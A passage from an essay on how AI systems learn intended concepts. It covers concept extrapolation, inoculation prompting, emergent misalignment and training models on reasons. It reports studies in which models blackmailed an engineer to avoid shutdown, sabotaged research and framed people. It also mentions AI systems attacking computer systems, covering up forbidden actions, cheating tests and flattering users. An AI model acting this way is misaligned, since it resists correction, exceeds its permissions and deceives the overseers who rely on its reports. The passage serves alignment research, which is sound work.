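Simply rewarding disagreement would not work. If one head detected insults, another could disagree with it everywhere by detecting insults and giving the opposite answer. The researchers instead minimise the *mutual information* between two heads' answers *a* and *b*,

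the sum, over all *a* and *b*, of *p*(*a*, *b*) × log₂ [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) × *p*(*b*))].

Suppose each head classifies half of the unlabelled remarks as cruel. Their mutual information is 1 bit if they always agree or always disagree, because either way one head's output determines the other's. It is 0 if they agree on a random half of the remarks, as they might if one head tracked insults and the other tracked something unrelated. People then label the remarks on which the heads differ most, and the developers keep the head that gets most of these right.

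In one test, every water bird in the labelled photographs was on water and every land bird was on land. The network's better head was 82.4% accurate on the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately in the ordinary way. With four labels from the new setting, the method beat two others that used 128. On a standard set of celebrity photographs, its accuracy on the hardest group was only 55%. A rival method reached 81.1%, but only when its developers could tune it using labels that identified the hardest group.

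The unlabelled examples have to include cases where the rules give different verdicts. If a website's collection contained no polite humiliations, "remarks meant to hurt" and "insults meant to hurt" would give the same verdicts throughout, so there would be no example on which people's answers could distinguish the two rules. The network also has to be able to represent the intended rule. A filter that reads only the words of a remark can't have a head that tracks what the sender knew. If both conditions hold and people answer correctly, the method can extend agreement from the training cases to the kinds of case in the unlabelled collection. This agreement would be actual co-extension only if the collection covered every kind of case that ever arises.

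Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI, calls the wider task *concept extrapolation*. In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* on AXRP, he describes labelled pictures that show either two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. People see two features that could explain the labels, the upper digit and the lower digit. But every curve of every digit would sort the pictures just as well, so there are really hundreds of such features. The new pictures determine which features are worth asking about. If pictures of a zero above a one start to appear, it becomes useful to ask whether the top or the bottom digit counts.

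*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to the coin game. Its program first learned on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward, and produced two candidate goals. One turned out to match reaching the end of the level, and the other getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture for each.

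| Program | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Two candidate goals, pursuing the average of both | 65.4% |
| Two candidate goals, after a person chose one | 71.7% |

A single answer from a person helped, although the program still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The method is proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it finds candidate goals, so outsiders can't easily tell how well it would work when many goals are plausible.

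Armstrong is hopeful about the harder problem of the button and the strawberry. He accepts that for a machine trained on videos of happy people, the goal "make videos like these" will always fit the training data best. But he thinks "make actual people happy" is the next simplest goal for a machine with a good model of the world, and much easier to find than a rule about share prices or the moons of Jupiter. He strongly believes this but hasn't proved it. If he is right, people could reject the first goal and accept the second.

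Sometimes a concept's existing meaning doesn't settle the question. Armstrong's example is the old idea of temperature, which has at least two successors: a quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. Someone asked which of them "temperature" had always meant would have to choose. The labeller asked about a clumsy joke may have to choose too.

### The same answers with a different instruction

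What a language model learns from an answer also depends on the request. Researchers found that models trained to write insecure code also became hostile in unrelated conversations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The effect was weaker when the requests in the training data explained that the code was for teaching. Code written on request for a class can be just as insecure without suggesting anything bad about the writer.

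*Inoculation prompting* uses this deliberately. Developers instruct the model to show the unwanted behaviour in the training examples, and remove that instruction when they use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect.

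The researchers' explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish responses unsurprising, so training puts little pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. An experiment with invented characters supports this. The researchers first taught a smaller model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish. An instruction that relied on these associations worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned them.

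Developers could do the same with remarks 1 to 6, on which "cruel" and "insults the person addressed" agree, by putting "In this exercise, call a remark cruel if it contains an insult" before each one. The labels would then follow the instruction, so a language model would have little reason to change how it uses "cruel" elsewhere. But it would also learn nothing from them about polite humiliation. Without the instruction, the model would fall back on whatever concept of cruelty it had acquired from earlier text. Inoculation can protect a good concept from misleading examples, but it can't raise that concept's grade of agreement.

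Developers also have to know which rival rule to name. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned the ambience always scored 3 or 4 and the rest scored 2 or less. They tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern. The best instruction told the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience, and it recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. Instructions that named an irrelevant feature, such as food or shoe size, did much worse.

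They also trained a model entirely on programs that passed one visible test by cheating. With two of their four inoculating instructions, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before, presumably because it had still learned about syntax and following requests.

Small changes in an instruction's wording can matter a lot. In an experiment meant to stop a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour before training. In four of their five tests, the strength of this effect correlated with the instruction's success, with coefficients from 0.57 to 0.90.

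*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often fail to produce any harmful behaviour, perhaps because models refuse harmful requests. "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better than the paper's other instructions. If refusals are the cause, models with better safety training may be harder to inoculate.

Inoculation also doesn't eliminate the unwanted behaviour. Tan's group found that prompting an inoculated model with "You write insecure code" could still make it hostile in unrelated conversations, even though that sentence had not appeared in training and contains no instruction to be hostile.

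### Adding the reasons

Labellers can also give reasons for their labels. If a labeller writes that "You are too stupid for this course" is cruel because it humiliates someone who asked for help, the reason provides evidence against the rule about insults that the label alone does not. Kripke's sceptic could reinterpret the words in the reason too, but a language model already connects words like "humiliate" with many other situations.

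*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how reasons affect a model's conduct rather than its labels. Claude is a language model made by Anthropic, where the researchers work. In earlier tests, Claude and other models acting on their own in fictional companies sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4, then measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They measured training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

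| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists them and discusses its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More data of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second and third rows, the AI in the examples never gives in to the temptation. The rows differ in what it writes about its choice. To get the fuller answers, the researchers gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, and then deleted these instructions before training.

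The last row is more surprising because in the advice data the AI only discusses a person's dilemma, whereas in the tests the AI itself has to act. The advice data also led to better results than the imitation temptations in a broader automated audit. Anthropic trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on imitation temptations, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

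Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the action. Their results fit this, but the extra instructions may have changed the attitude of the answers as well as adding reasons. The quality of the advice also mattered. As a last step, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training, even though the model that wrote the answers had already been told to follow the constitution.

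In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. But models trained this way answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This resembles Hare's "inverted commas" use of value words, in which a speaker calls something good to report that others value it, without endorsing it.

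This kind of training depends on developers being able to write good reasons and on the model acting on them, not just repeating them. The tests provide evidence of agreement in some situations unlike the training cases, which is stronger evidence than agreement on the training cases alone. They don't establish that the learned and intended concepts cover exactly the same cases, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would cause harm. The researchers also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewards cheating.

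Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

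In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the faults on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods did better than those designed by 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

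These findings are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests can already measure, so the agents could see whether a fix worked and try again. Lindsey is writing about character in general, which has no such test. It is much easier for a developer to train a model to stop flattering people than to train it to recognise every form of cruelty, including forms nobody has thought of.

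### Learning what people find similar

Changing which cases a system treats as similar can also change how it handles new ones. Suppose a program predicts how cruel a remark is by averaging the labels of earlier remarks, giving more weight to similar ones. It has two labelled remarks, "Thanks, that fixed it" (0) and "You are too stupid for this course" (1). If it scores the note about the exam by comparing wording, it might give these remarks weights of 0.8 and 0.2, for a predicted score of 0.2. If it compares what the senders are doing to their readers, the same labels might get weights of 0.1 and 0.9, for a score of 0.9.

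Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether learners with a more human-like measure of similarity learn human values better. They collected people's ratings of short descriptions of actions, and compared people's judgments of how similar the actions were with those of language models. Simulated learners then chose actions and received the human ratings as rewards. Learners whose measure of similarity was closer to people's made fewer harmful choices while learning and predicted the ratings of new actions better. This held for ten kinds of value judgment, including fairness and honesty.

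This is an inductive bias that developers can measure and perhaps train. It might help with mistakes like the one GPT-4o-mini made about shaving an elder. It is also the closest equivalent in machine learning to the shared reactions in McDowell's account. But relying on it assumes that people's judgments of similarity follow the features that matter to the value, and people can all overlook the same feature. The English crowds who enjoyed bear-baiting presumably thought it had more in common with other sports than with torture. A learner with their sense of similarity would match their verdicts on new cases, so it would at best achieve actual co-extension with their use of "cruel".

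### Extending concepts as people would on reflection

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AIs will need to do more than match people's first reactions. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he compares philosophy to generalising from training data. People have firm intuitions about how to apply a concept in familiar cases. In unfamiliar ones, they revise their intuitions and general principles in light of each other until the two fit together. In the podcast interview, Armstrong gives a historical example of a concept changing this way. The people who wrote "all men are created equal" didn't have votes for women in mind, but he sees votes for women as a fairly direct development of that idea.

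Carlsmith writes "human-like" philosophy rather than "correct" philosophy because there may be no uniquely correct way to extend a concept. For example, there may be no objective fact about whether existing moral practice permits medical experiments on pigs. People could still care a great deal about extending their practice their own way, even if they can't say what that way is. Different people might also extend the same concept differently after reflection, so a developer has to decide whose reflection counts, as with Lewis's "we".

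In his view, an AI must be both capable of this kind of philosophy and disposed to use it when it acts. He expects advanced AIs to become capable by default, just as Yudkowsky expected them to be able to predict people's approval. He thinks the main difficulty is giving them the disposition.

His chief example is manipulation. Brainwashing is clearly manipulative, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric is manipulative. An AI that could predict precisely how people would react to each possible sentence would constantly face such questions, in forms no parent, teacher or advertiser has met. Asking people would often not help, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might be no time. The AI might also foresee that people would answer yes if it explained the case one way and no if it explained it another, so choosing an explanation would itself raise the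 question of manipulation. There would then be no neutral way to ask people, as methods like that of Lee and colleagues do to settle disputed cases.

Carlsmith doesn't think an AI's concepts have to match people's exactly. An AI with a slightly different idea of honesty, and a slightly different way of extending it, could still be honest wherever it matters. Its concepts have to withstand only as much optimisation as it applies to them, and a system that avoids lying applies less to its concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as possible. Many of the worst things an AI could do, such as killing people or escaping from its developers' control, are easy to recognise as wrong without subtle philosophy. A borderline case often matters less because it is borderline, so someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer counts as alive.

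His standard is therefore agreement, after reflection, on the possible cases that a system will face and that have serious consequences. This is weaker than sameness of meaning or necessary co-extension. He suggests that developers first build AIs that are safe in obvious ways, then use them to help with the subtler questions. Manipulation is an exception, because the AIs helping with this research could already be manipulating the researchers.

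To train the disposition, he recommends collecting good examples of people working out how to apply a concept in a new situation, and studying how AIs change their views when given a chance to reflect. It is hard to tell whether the people or AIs have done this well. A weather forecast can be checked against the weather, but no similar event shows whether someone was right to decide that a piece of rhetoric was not manipulative. Even if people come to agree with the decision, they may agree because the rhetoric manipulated them.
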